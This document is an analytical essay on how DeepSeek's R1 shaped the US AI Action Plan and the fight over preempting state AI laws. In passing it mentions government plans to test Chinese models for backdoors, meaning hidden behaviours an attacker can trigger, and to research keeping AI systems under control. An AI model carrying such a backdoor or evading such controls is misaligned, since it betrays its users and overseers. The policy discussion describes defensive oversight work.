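- Officials should help to create a better financial market for computing power. A start-up or university that wants about a thousand AI chips at a low price often has to commit itself for two or three years, according to Lambert. The drafters had in mind something like the markets for oil or grain, where buyers can pay for immediate delivery or fix a price now for delivery later.
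- The government should expand the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing, data and models.
- The Commerce Department should bring companies and other interested groups together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models.

None of these measures funds an American rival to R1. Lambert welcomed the plan's chapter on open models and thought it supported them "for the right reasons", but he saw a gap between the goal and the means. The research programme spreads small amounts of computing across many universities, while training a strong open model takes a large amount in one place. He also wanted a mention of immigration, which he considered essential to American AI research. The plan also doesn't give American companies a stronger business reason to publish open models.

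DeepSeek probably helped make open models a priority and supplied the geopolitical reason for supporting them. It had less effect on the plan's measures, some of which were already under way. By July, DeepSeek was also no longer the only important Chinese developer of open models. Lambert observed that American start-ups building on open models mostly used Alibaba's Qwen.

### Tests of Chinese models

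The AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to test Chinese or other foreign models in two of its chapters. Under the free speech chapter, CAISI is to study frontier models from China and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely they follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. Under the national security chapter, it is to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence", including backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger), in adversaries' models used in the American economy. The plan also calls for CAISI to compare American and foreign capabilities and track the adoption of foreign models.

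Few Americans outside the industry used a Chinese chatbot until DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, so a programme like this would have had little urgency before then. Anthropic and OpenAI warned about the dangers of DeepSeek's models in their March submissions, and the House committee on China published a report on the company on 16 April. Ball had most of the text in place about two weeks later. Nobody involved has said which of these events prompted the recommendation, but all of them concerned DeepSeek.

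The part about Party talking points may have another source. In the same chapter, the AI Action Plan asks agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias", a demand aimed at American companies. A White House already concerned about political bias in AI might have wanted to check Chinese models for it even without DeepSeek. Lambert worried that tests of national values would become part of the argument over "woke AI". He was relieved that the plan made an early ban on DeepSeek or Qwen look unlikely.

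When Kratsios was asked at CSIS about CAISI, he described its job as measurement science, which means working out reliable ways to test what a model can do. Any bank or hospital could then use those methods. He did not mention Chinese models in his answer.

The plan also tells intelligence agencies and others to collect and share more information about foreign frontier AI projects. This looks like a response to officials' surprise in January, although a government that believed it was in a race would want such information anyway. Ball told Statecraft that this recommendation was among the hardest to carry out.

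### Red tape, state rules and permits

The plan's first chapter, on "red tape", is where one would expect to find Sacks's argument about China. Its wording is milder than his. In January he had said that Order 14110 "hamstrung" American companies. According to the plan, the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This claim is easier to defend because it is about rules that might have followed.

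Ball went further in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He agreed that few American laws governed the development of frontier models and that progress there was fast. He said the drafters were more concerned with old rules that stop people from using AI, such as laws that require a person to inspect a construction site even if drones could monitor it continuously. Such rules may well deserve repeal, but they did not help DeepSeek catch up with OpenAI. Ball, who drafted the plan, thus did not believe the second premise of Sacks's argument, that existing American rules were slowing model developers enough to matter.

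To serve this broader aim, the AI Action Plan recommends that OSTP ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, and that agencies revise or repeal them. It also recommends that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, review investigations begun under Biden and try to change past settlements that burden AI companies too heavily.

The plan proposes that agencies that distribute AI funding consider a state's AI rules and limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. It adds that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that the target was the most heavily regulatory state bills, not laws on matters such as deepfakes. Kratsios called the plan's measures on state laws "pretty niche" and said that a real solution needed Congress.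 Ball had linked R1 to state laws in January, as had OpenAI in March, so DeepSeek may have strengthened the case for acting. But the chapter justifies the funding limits by the importance of AI and its early stage, without referring to China.

The plan's proposals for faster data centre and power plant permits have even less to do with DeepSeek. The plan would exempt routine data centre work from full environmental review, put large projects through an existing fast-track process and open federal land for construction. It mentions China here for expanding its grid while America's energy capacity stagnated. Investors had taken R1 as a sign that AI companies might need fewer chips, and so fewer data centres. Amodei's reply, that efficiency raises spending, would have supported more building, but the plan does not use it.

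The plan's ideas about power came from American research on the grid. Ball cited a Duke University study that estimated existing plants could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their demand for 0.25% of the year, or about 22 hours. Utilities build for the hottest afternoon of the summer, so they have spare capacity at most other times. The plan therefore asks officials to explore ways for large customers to manage their power use when the grid is under strain.

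### Export controls

The plan devotes three chapters to controls on chips and the machines that make them. The first, on enforcement, recommends that officials explore features that reveal a chip's location, to make sure it has not reached a forbidden country. It also recommends that intelligence agencies help the Commerce Department find smuggled chips, and that officials check buyers more often where the risk of smuggling is high.

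The second chapter proposes controls on components of chipmaking machines, since existing rules cover the complete machines but leave out many of their parts. The third proposes putting pressure on allies that sell China what American companies may not, using tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

The plan does not specify which AI chips China may buy. It calls denying advanced computing to foreign adversaries a matter of national security, but that same month the administration had told Nvidia it could sell the H20 to China again. Ball told Statecraft that the plan takes no position on what the chip rules should be and calls only for enforcing whatever rules exist. Kratsios said at CSIS that the most advanced chips should stay out of China and that each H20 sale would still need a licence. This left the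 administration free to change the rules, which it later both tightened and loosened.

DeepSeek had given supporters of stricter enforcement a good example, which Lutnick and the House committee on China both used. Ball, however, had thought in January that R1 was little evidence of whether controls worked, because DeepSeek had trained on chips that the first rules did not cover. He thought controls could not stop one company from reaching a given test score but could limit how many people China could serve with AI, which mattered more for its economy and armed forces. The plan's focus on chipmaking machines fits this view, because without them China cannot easily make up the shortage itself. But Kratsios traced those controls to Trump's first term, and worries about smuggling also predated R1, so DeepSeek probably had little influence on these chapters.

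### Interpretability, evaluations and biosecurity

Some of the plan is hard to describe as deregulation. In the chapter on interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, the White House admits that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to study interpretability and ways to keep AI systems under control and make them resist attack. Other chapters recommend guidelines for testing AI, secure places to try it out, and plans for emergencies in which AI systems fail. The plan also says CAISI should work with American developers to test frontier models for national security risks, including the risk that the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

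The plan's biosecurity chapter proposes a new requirement that any institution receiving federal research money buy made-to-order DNA only from suppliers that verify customers and screen orders for parts of dangerous viruses. The government would enforce this instead of relying on a promise. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he had praised Biden's 2024 framework on the subject and had helped rewrite it in a stronger form. He saw nothing odd in the two administrations sharing such ideas, which he compared to both parties accepting that interest rates exist.

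R1 could have supported the case for the DNA rule, since screening at the supplier works even if a criminal has used an open-weight model without safeguards. But the Biden framework predates R1, and neither Ball nor the plan links R1 to the rule.

Race framing does not have to lead to fewer safeguards. The AI Action Plan justifies interpretability research on the ground that the armed forces cannot rely on systems they do not understand. But Kratsios told CSIS that Biden's officials had let fear of AI drive nearly all their policy, and that existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, was one subject among about 90 in the plan. He also called Order 14110's reporting threshold arbitrary and said that more than 33 models had already passed it, though DeepSeek's V3 was not one of them.

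### Trump's speech and the three orders

Trump presented the plan at a Washington summit that Sacks had helped to organise. He promised that America would win the AI race, and said he was getting along "very well" with China and finishing a trade deal with it. According to Rev's transcript of the speech, *Trump AI Action Plan*, he then said AI companies could not pay for every article or book used to train a model, a subject the plan leaves out. He called paying for them all "not doable" and added, "China's not doing it." Immediately afterwards, he said the United States was leading China "very substantially".

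Trump argued, as Google had in March, that a developer would need thousands of contracts, though licences covering many publishers at a time might solve part of that problem. He also made OpenAI's argument that American developers compete with rivals who take the data for free, but he gave no evidence of what Chinese developers pay. The large lead he claimed also weakens that argument, since a country well ahead can better afford licences, though he could reply that the lead exists because American companies have not had to buy them. He did not turn his view into policy. A week later Kratsios said there was little the executive branch could do, because the courts were deciding what counts as fair use.

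Trump also asked for a single federal standard to replace state AI laws, arguing that a company operating under 50 sets of rules has to follow the strictest. Like the practical argument about copyright, this argument would apply even without a foreign rival.

He signed three executive orders that day:

- The first speeds up federal permits for data centres, factories and power plants. Trump said that China had added 11 times as much generating capacity as the United States in Biden's last year.
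- The second promotes the export of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. Federal lenders such as the Export-Import Bank are to help foreign buyers pay for them.
- The third bars federal agencies from buying AI models that push partisan or ideological agendas. It does not restrict what companies sell to anyone else. Ball expected developers to comply mainly by disclosing how they instruct and test their models.

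The export order is the most plausible of the three as a response to DeepSeek, because a free Chinese model might attract countries that would otherwise pay for an American one. But Kratsios traced the order to his experience with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In Trump's first term he had tried to persuade foreign ministers to remove Huawei's equipment, and had found that the United States could not match the company's offer of a complete, financed system. He feared that governments would soon run their tax and health services on a rival's AI. His argument fits DeepSeek less well than Huawei, because a country can download R1 for free and run it on the American chips that the programme helps it to buy.

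### The plan without DeepSeek

The White House would almost certainly have published a plan in the summer of 2025 that promised to win a race, cut regulation and build power plants even if DeepSeek had never released R1. Before the plan came out, Order 14179 had set the goal of AI dominance and called for AI free from ideological bias. Ball traced two of the plan's themes, "human flourishing" and "free speech", to the 2024 campaign, and Trump reminded his audience that "drill, baby, drill" and "build, baby, build" were campaign slogans.

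The table grades DeepSeek's likely influence on each group of provisions, given what was in place before R1.

| Provision | What existed before R1 | DeepSeek's likely influence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Chinese models | A federal institute for testing AI | Strong |
| Support for open-weight models | A favourable report under Biden; a research computing pilot | Fairly strong on the priority, weak on the measures |
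| Intelligence on foreign AI projects | General concern about China | Moderate |
| Enforcement of chip controls | Controls since 2022; worries about smuggling | Weak to moderate |
| Export of American AI packages | The first-term campaign against Huawei | Weak |
| Funding limits for states with burdensome rules | Hundreds of state AI bills | Weak |
| Repeal of federal rules | Campaign promises; Order 14179 soon after | Weak |
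| Permits and power | Campaign promises; a Biden order on data centres | Very weak |
| Interpretability and biosecurity | Similar work under Biden | None visible |

These grades rest on circumstantial evidence. Ball might have written the same chapter on open models without R1, since in 2024 he had criticised California's SB 1047, a bill that supporters of open models opposed. CAISI might have started testing Chinese models anyway once enough American start-ups had adopted Qwen. In both cases DeepSeek may only have brought forward something likely to happen within a year or so.

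Those who had cited DeepSeek in March got mixed results. Meta and other supporters of open models got the government's endorsement. Anthropic got a continued role for federal testing, as well as promises of stronger enforcement of chip export controls. OpenAI got tests of Chinese models but no ban, and only the small funding measure against state laws. The companies' only gain on copyright was support in a presidential speech.

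### What the government had done by late 2026

Ball left the White House in August 2025. He told Statecraft that carrying out the plan would be even harder than writing it had been. He thought agencies would act only as long as senior people in the White House kept asking about it.

The recommendation that owed most to DeepSeek, that CAISI test Chinese models, was carried out most fully and became a regular programme. The first test came two months after the plan, and by the summer of 2026 CAISI had tested models from three Chinese companies. Testing of American models also expanded, through the voluntary early access set out in the executive order of June 2026.

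Some of the Action Plan's building and research measures began early. In September 2025 the Energy Department invited proposals for AI data centres at its Idaho laboratory and required each to include a security plan, according to an editor's note in Statecraft. The National Science Foundation announced a $100 million programme for automated laboratories that researchers can use remotely, which matches a recommendation in the Action Plan's chapter on science.

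The government's record on chips was contradictory. The November 2026 rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies addresses a danger Kratsios had described at CSIS, that Chinese developers would train large models in data centres abroad. He had thought this easier to detect than people assumed, because few customers pay for training runs that cost billions of dollars. But by then officials had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deny adversaries advanced computing.

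The plan set the goal that America should have the leading open models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, too soon after the plan to have been prompted by it. A year later, by CAISI's assessment, the best open-weight model for coding was probably Chinese.

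## State AI laws and the attempts to override them

Three weeks before the AI Action Plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The moratorium's supporters had spent the spring arguing that state rules would help China, often using DeepSeek as their example. Much of the opposition came from their own party. In late July 2025, after the vote, Kratsios said that only Congress could properly deal with state AI laws.

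### The House hearing on DeepSeek

On 8 April 2025 a subcommittee of the House science committee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". One witness, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, used R1 to argue for limiting state AI legislation. The first heading in his written testimony, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2025), is "China Has Caught Up". He listed the models that Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese start-up Manus had released within two months of R1, and concluded that the United States could not contain Chinese AI with export controls and would have to outpace it. One of his eight recommendations was a national framework that would either override almost 1,000 pending state and local proposals or put a moratorium on them.

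Thierer had made the same connection in February. In the R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*, he called the growing patchwork of state and local rules perhaps the greatest policy threat to American AI. He argued that internet companies had thrived because Congress and the Clinton administration created a single national market for online speech and commerce in the 1990s, and that conflicting state rules would break up the equivalent market for AI. DeepSeek makes this argument more urgent, but its validity doesn't depend on DeepSeek because it concerns trade between American states.

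Jay Obernolte, the subcommittee's chairman, opened his questions with the number of state AI bills, according to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*. Thierer suggested a moratorium like the one Congress had placed on internet taxes. Congress set that moratorium at three years in 1998 and then kept extending it, though the institute describes it as lasting ten years. It applied only to taxes on internet access and taxes that singled out online commerce, so it is a weak precedent for suspending state laws on safety, privacy or fraud.

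The other witnesses drew different lessons from DeepSeek. Gregory Allen of CSIS thought the press coverage was out of proportion to the company's technical achievements, since its models were comparable to the best American ones of the previous summer. Allen's prepared statement is mostly about chips and does not mention state laws. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress rejected the Sputnik comparison in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (Fist, 2025). He wrote that DeepSeek was about eight months behind and that, unlike the Soviets, it had given its work away and relied on American technology. He wanted prizes for open American models, an interpretability programme as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, and a government team able to assess foreign models before they made headlines.

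Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI at New York University, told the subcommittee that a Cold War over AI would benefit nobody, because people under pressure find cheaper and better ways to do things, Huot-Marchand reports. She called for sustained federal investment in research, according to TechTarget.

Republicans on the subcommittee said that blocking state AI proposals could help the country compete with DeepSeek, and Democrats replied that the Trump administration's cuts to research would do more harm, according to *Blocking state AI proposals debated at US House hearing on DeepSeek* (Miller, 2025). Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed that China was only months behind. But she took a rumoured two-thirds cut to the National Science Foundation's budget as a sign that the country was "packing it up and going home" (Stevens, 2025).

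Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the full committee, gave the more specific example that the foundation had funded the early work of Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (Lofgren, 2025). DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, so her example connects research funding to R1 more closely than anyone at the hearing connected state laws to it. It also shows a limit of her remedy, because Chinese companies can read published American research too.

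### The Senate hearing on winning the AI race

On 8 May, the Senate Commerce Committee questioned four company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Dawn's *AI giants give Congress policy wishlist for beating China* (2025) connects the committee's interest in cutting regulation to the shock of DeepSeek. Ted Cruz, the chairman, said the country faced a choice between American freedom and European "command and control" policies. After the hearing, he said losing the race to China would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

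According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said that states including California and Texas were considering burdensome rules while the American lead was shrinking to about six months. She asked Altman how a patchwork of state laws would affect competitiveness. He said it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" and that several of the pending bills could pass and would slow OpenAI down. Lummis asked whether any witness disagreed, and none did.

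Neither Lummis nor Altman said that a state rule had shrunk the lead. Altman was predicting the effect of bills that might pass. Intrator gave a more concrete reason for concern, which was that a company cannot move a data centre after building it, so a later state law could leave it with an expensive building it cannot fully use. That is a sensible worry for an investor, but it does not depend on competition with China.

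When Cruz asked how important DeepSeek was, Altman answered, "Not a huge deal." He said the company had made a good open-source model and an app that had briefly overtaken ChatGPT but seemed unlikely to replace it. Su and Smith thought DeepSeek mattered somewhat more, and both said that constraints had pushed it to work differently. Intrator thought its main effect was to alert the public to Chinese competition. In March, OpenAI had cited DeepSeek to support its request for relief from state laws. By May, Altman, its chief executive, was playing DeepSeek down while asking for the same relief, so the request does not seem to have depended on how strong DeepSeek was.

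Several senators objected to parts of the argument. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval before release, and that the country should know what it was racing for. He asked whether self-regulation was enough, and Altman said it was not. Ed Markey of Massachusetts said that biased algorithms were already harming mortgage and job applicants. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois called the administration's research cuts self-sabotage.

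Two less prominent exchanges turned out to matter more. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said Congress could not repeat the mistakes of the social media era, which had harmed children, and Altman agreed that the early internet had not protected children particularly well. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, brought up a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and faces. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was one of the bill's two lead sponsors.

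In his last question, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI rules, or some other form of federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones. Altman did not know what a learning period meant, but he liked the idea of a single light federal approach. Smith wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and reviews before release. These answers supported replacing state rules with federal ones, whereas a moratorium would block state rules without replacing them.

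The idea predated R1. Smith said it built on an article Cruz had co-written the previous year. A bipartisan House task force had also discussed federal preemption in its December 2024 report, which is excerpted in a later congressional hearing record.

### The moratorium's text and its defeat

Within a week of the Senate hearing, House Republicans added a moratorium to their budget bill. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI models and systems, according to Government Executive's *Reconciliation text includes $500 million for modernization and AI at Commerce* (2025).

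Putting the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill was a way around the Senate filibuster, because such a bill needs only a simple majority, while most bills need 60 of the 100 senators. Under the Byrd rule, every provision in a reconciliation bill has to concern spending, revenue or debt. Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* suggests that House Republicans may have met this test by tying the moratorium to $500 million for AI and new computer systems at the Commerce Department. The draft from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) appropriates that money in a section on modernising information technology.

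Supporters continued to cite competition with China. On 21 May, the day before the House passed the bill, a subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation and American leadership. Republicans at the hearing criticised Europe's AI Act and stressed the need to stay ahead of China, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2025). Thierer, who also testified, said in a statement republished by the R Street Institute that a moratorium would help American companies "invest and compete against China and the rest of the world".

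In the Senate, Cruz and Blackburn negotiated a weaker version. It differed from the House text in three ways:

- It would have lasted five years instead of ten, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.
- It would have applied to states that wanted a share of half a billion dollars in federal money for AI infrastructure, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. A state could have kept its laws by giving up the money.
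- It exempted state laws on deceptive practices, children's safety online, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. CFO Dive reports that Howard Lutnick called the result a "pragmatic compromise".

Critics said that, despite its exemptions, the proposal would still have affected any state rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. A law to protect children from chatbots, for example, might have qualified for an exemption but lost it because of the burden it placed on developers.

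Blackburn withdrew from the deal on 30 June. She offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, joined by Markey, Maine Republican Susan Collins, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. The amendment passed shortly after 4 a.m. the next day. Only Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, voted to keep the moratorium.

The 99-1 margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for Blackburn's amendment. The moratorium's supporters had little to gain from defending it after the compromise collapsed. The defeat was still significant, because Sacks and Kratsios had both backed the moratorium and it was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

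### Why fear of China was not enough

Few of the objections that defeated the moratorium concerned how close China was to the US in AI. Blackburn said the text could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. Her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry and had passed a law in 2024 to protect performers from AI imitations of their voices. She did not oppose preemption in principle, but she would not block state laws until Congress had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy.

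Republicans elsewhere also wanted to keep their states' laws. Some thought those laws were valuable, and some feared that the moratorium would put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The moratorium was tied to money because it was part of a budget bill. State attorneys general opposed it in a letter sent to the Speaker of the House through their national association on 16 May. Governors and campaign groups across the political spectrum joined the opposition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*.

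After the deal fell through, Cruz named some of those who "hated the moratorium". According to PBS, he listed China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups that he said wanted to use state rules to impose "woke AI". He left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed it. His claim about China follows from his argument that American rules benefit China, since its government would then want to keep them. But the claim does not rebut the objection of a Republican governor who wanted to enforce a law against deepfakes.

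The moratorium was much broader than the argument for it. State rules could help Chinese companies only by slowing the few American companies that build frontier models. The House text covered far more than those companies, and it is hard to see how some of the laws it would have blocked, such as bans on imitating a singer's voice, could help DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google had asked mainly for relief from state rules on frontier models. A moratorium limited to those rules would have avoided many of the objections about children and performers, though not the objection that Congress had offered no rules of its own.

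The length of the suspension was also hard to justify by the race, since Lummis had warned of a six-month lead and the House wanted to suspend state laws for ten years. Even if companies need a long period of certainty before they invest, the bill would have limited states' powers until 2035, and nobody in 2025 could predict what harms from AI they might need to address by then.

The vote on the budget bill was so close that it also gave Republicans with doubts unusual power. The Senate passed the bill later that day by 51 votes to 50, with Vance breaking the tie. Three Republicans voted against it, and a fourth Republican vote against it would have defeated it. The party's leaders therefore had good reason to drop a provision that was dividing the party.

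### What the public wanted

Most Americans do not seem to have shared the view that rules should give way to speed. In a Gallup survey from late April and early May 2025, around the time of the Senate hearing, about 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Gallup did not mention China in the question, and some people might have answered differently if told that slower development would mean losing to a rival. But the wording would have to change many answers to reverse such a wide gap.

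At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks cited different polling, from Stanford, in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He feared that a "fit of pessimism" would lead the US to overregulate AI and lose the race.

Those figures measure optimism about AI, not opposition to regulating it. Pessimists might use AI more readily if they trusted someone to check it. If the survey is a fair picture of Chinese opinion, people in China have welcomed AI even though their government imposes strict rules on public chatbots, including security assessments and content rules.

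### The executive order of December 2025

The administration kept trying to override state AI laws after the vote. The Action Plan proposed limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules. When Cruz later asked about laws in California and Colorado, Kratsios told him that a patchwork of state rules was "anti-innovation", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*. In the autumn, House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December.

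On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It describes a race with adversaries for supremacy and, in a phrase that Bove quotes, asks that American companies be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It does not name DeepSeek. The order relied on several kinds of pressure:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
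- The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous. States on the list could lose part of their federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions for their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers.
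- Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI rules. The draft was to leave some subjects to the states, including children's safety.

The White House seems to have learned from Blackburn's revolt, since the last exemption would have removed one of her main objections. But the exemption was an instruction to people drafting a bill and protected no state law by itself.

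A president cannot cancel a state law. The task force would have to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and there was no general federal AI statute. Government lawyers could argue instead that a state was interfering with commerce between states, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must house pigs whose meat is sold there, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

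The financial threat also has limits, because Congress controls federal spending and an agency can normally add only the conditions Congress has allowed. The Federal Communications Commission regulates communications networks, and it is doubtful whether its powers extend to companies that train language models. Still, the threat can work even if no court approves it. A governor whose state expects a large broadband grant may weaken or quietly drop a bill, and outsiders would struggle to tell why.

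States kept legislating after the order. Later in December, New York's governor signed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A similar California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. In Davos that month, Sacks was still warning that state laws could make America lose the race. By late 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules, and states could still enforce their own.

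### Sacks on Kimi K3

In July 2026, the day after Moonshot AI released the Chinese model Kimi K3, Sacks called its results "concerning", noting that a Chinese model had taken first place on a popular web programming test for the first time. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he added, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. By then he had given up the title of AI czar but co-chaired the president's council of science advisers.

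Sacks's reasoning had not changed since January 2025, but his position was weaker. After R1, he was defending a decision Trump had already taken, and the administration was not proposing new limits on American models. He was trying to prevent new rules after K3, and Trump himself had signed the voluntary testing order six weeks earlier. Anthropic had gone further and proposed that the government be able to block a frontier model that failed independent safety tests, with fines linked to a company's global revenue. Sacks blamed such ideas on "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their favour.

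K3 was better evidence than R1 that Chinese developers were close behind in some areas, but no better evidence that rules had held American companies back. The mandatory approval Sacks opposed did not exist, and the voluntary system was too new to have affected K3's American competitors much.

He had a stronger point about what federal approval could achieve. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July, and American officials cannot stop a Chinese company from doing so. Keeping an American model off the market achieves less if anyone can download a Chinese model with the same dangerous ability. But K3 was well behind the best American models in cyberattack tests, so delaying one of those models would still have kept some abilities out of general use for a time.

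The wider political response also differed from that of January 2025, when members of Congress called for tighter chip controls and Hawley introduced his bill to cut off Chinese AI within days. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes three difficult questions that people in Washington saw after K3: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get more countries to use American technology. None of these concerns state laws, but the first two concern new restrictions, so a strong Chinese model had become a reason to discuss controls as well as to oppose them.

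### Evidence that state laws slowed frontier developers

Supporters of preemption usually cited the number of bills, as OpenAI had in March. Thierer cited more than 600 AI bills in February 2025, most of them in the states, and almost 1,000 state and local proposals by April. In Davos, Sacks spoke of what would happen "if we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states". Like OpenAI's figure, these totals are a poor measure of the burden on developers. Sacks's wording also made a large number of possible laws sound much more like an existing problem.

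Cruz's main example at the Senate hearing was California's SB 1047, which he said had been "overwhelmingly defeated". In fact, the state legislature passed the bill and Newsom vetoed it. California came very close to enacting it, which supports Cruz's fear that a large state could impose strict rules on frontier developers. At most, though, the bill made companies prepare for rules that never took effect.

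The best figures on delay at that hearing suggested that the federal government held up companies longer than the states did. Smith said Microsoft could usually get its local and state permits for a data centre in six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24. These are building permits, not AI laws, but frontier developers need data centres and can measure how long the permits take. Cruz also said companies had announced over $1 trillion in new AI projects in the first months of 2025. They made these announcements while hundreds of state bills were pending, although some may have expected the federal government to override whatever passed.

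Altman gave an example of the kind of evidence that would help when he said that OpenAI often launched new features later in the European Union because of the long process there before a model could come out. European users had to wait, but this does not show that European rules delayed the building of the model. No witness named a product that an American company had withheld from a US state because of that state's AI law.

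Smith also said that most American companies of any size apply European privacy standards across the United States because following one set of rules is more efficient. AI developers could likewise follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, as Trump said they would have to, instead of running 50 compliance programmes. That would be a smaller burden than Altman's "50 different sets" suggests, but it would give California or New York a large say over products used in every other state. Someone who objects to that has a good argument for a federal standard.

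SB 53 is the first real test of the China race argument against state AI laws. It uses the same training compute threshold as Biden's Executive Order 14110 and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. Since the law took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to release new frontier models every few months. CAISI's estimate of China's lag shortened during 2026, but so many other things affect the lag that the change is almost no evidence of the law's effect.

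The laws may burden companies that use AI more than those that build it. Colorado's law on high-risk systems, for example, covers decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, and a small business that buys such a system has fewer lawyers than OpenAI. If rules like these discourage American businesses from adopting AI, they could affect economic competition with China. Supporters of preemption could make that case with data on compliance costs and on products that companies have delayed or withdrawn. At the 2025 hearings they relied mostly on the number of bills and how far China lags, neither of which measures a state law's effect on businesses.
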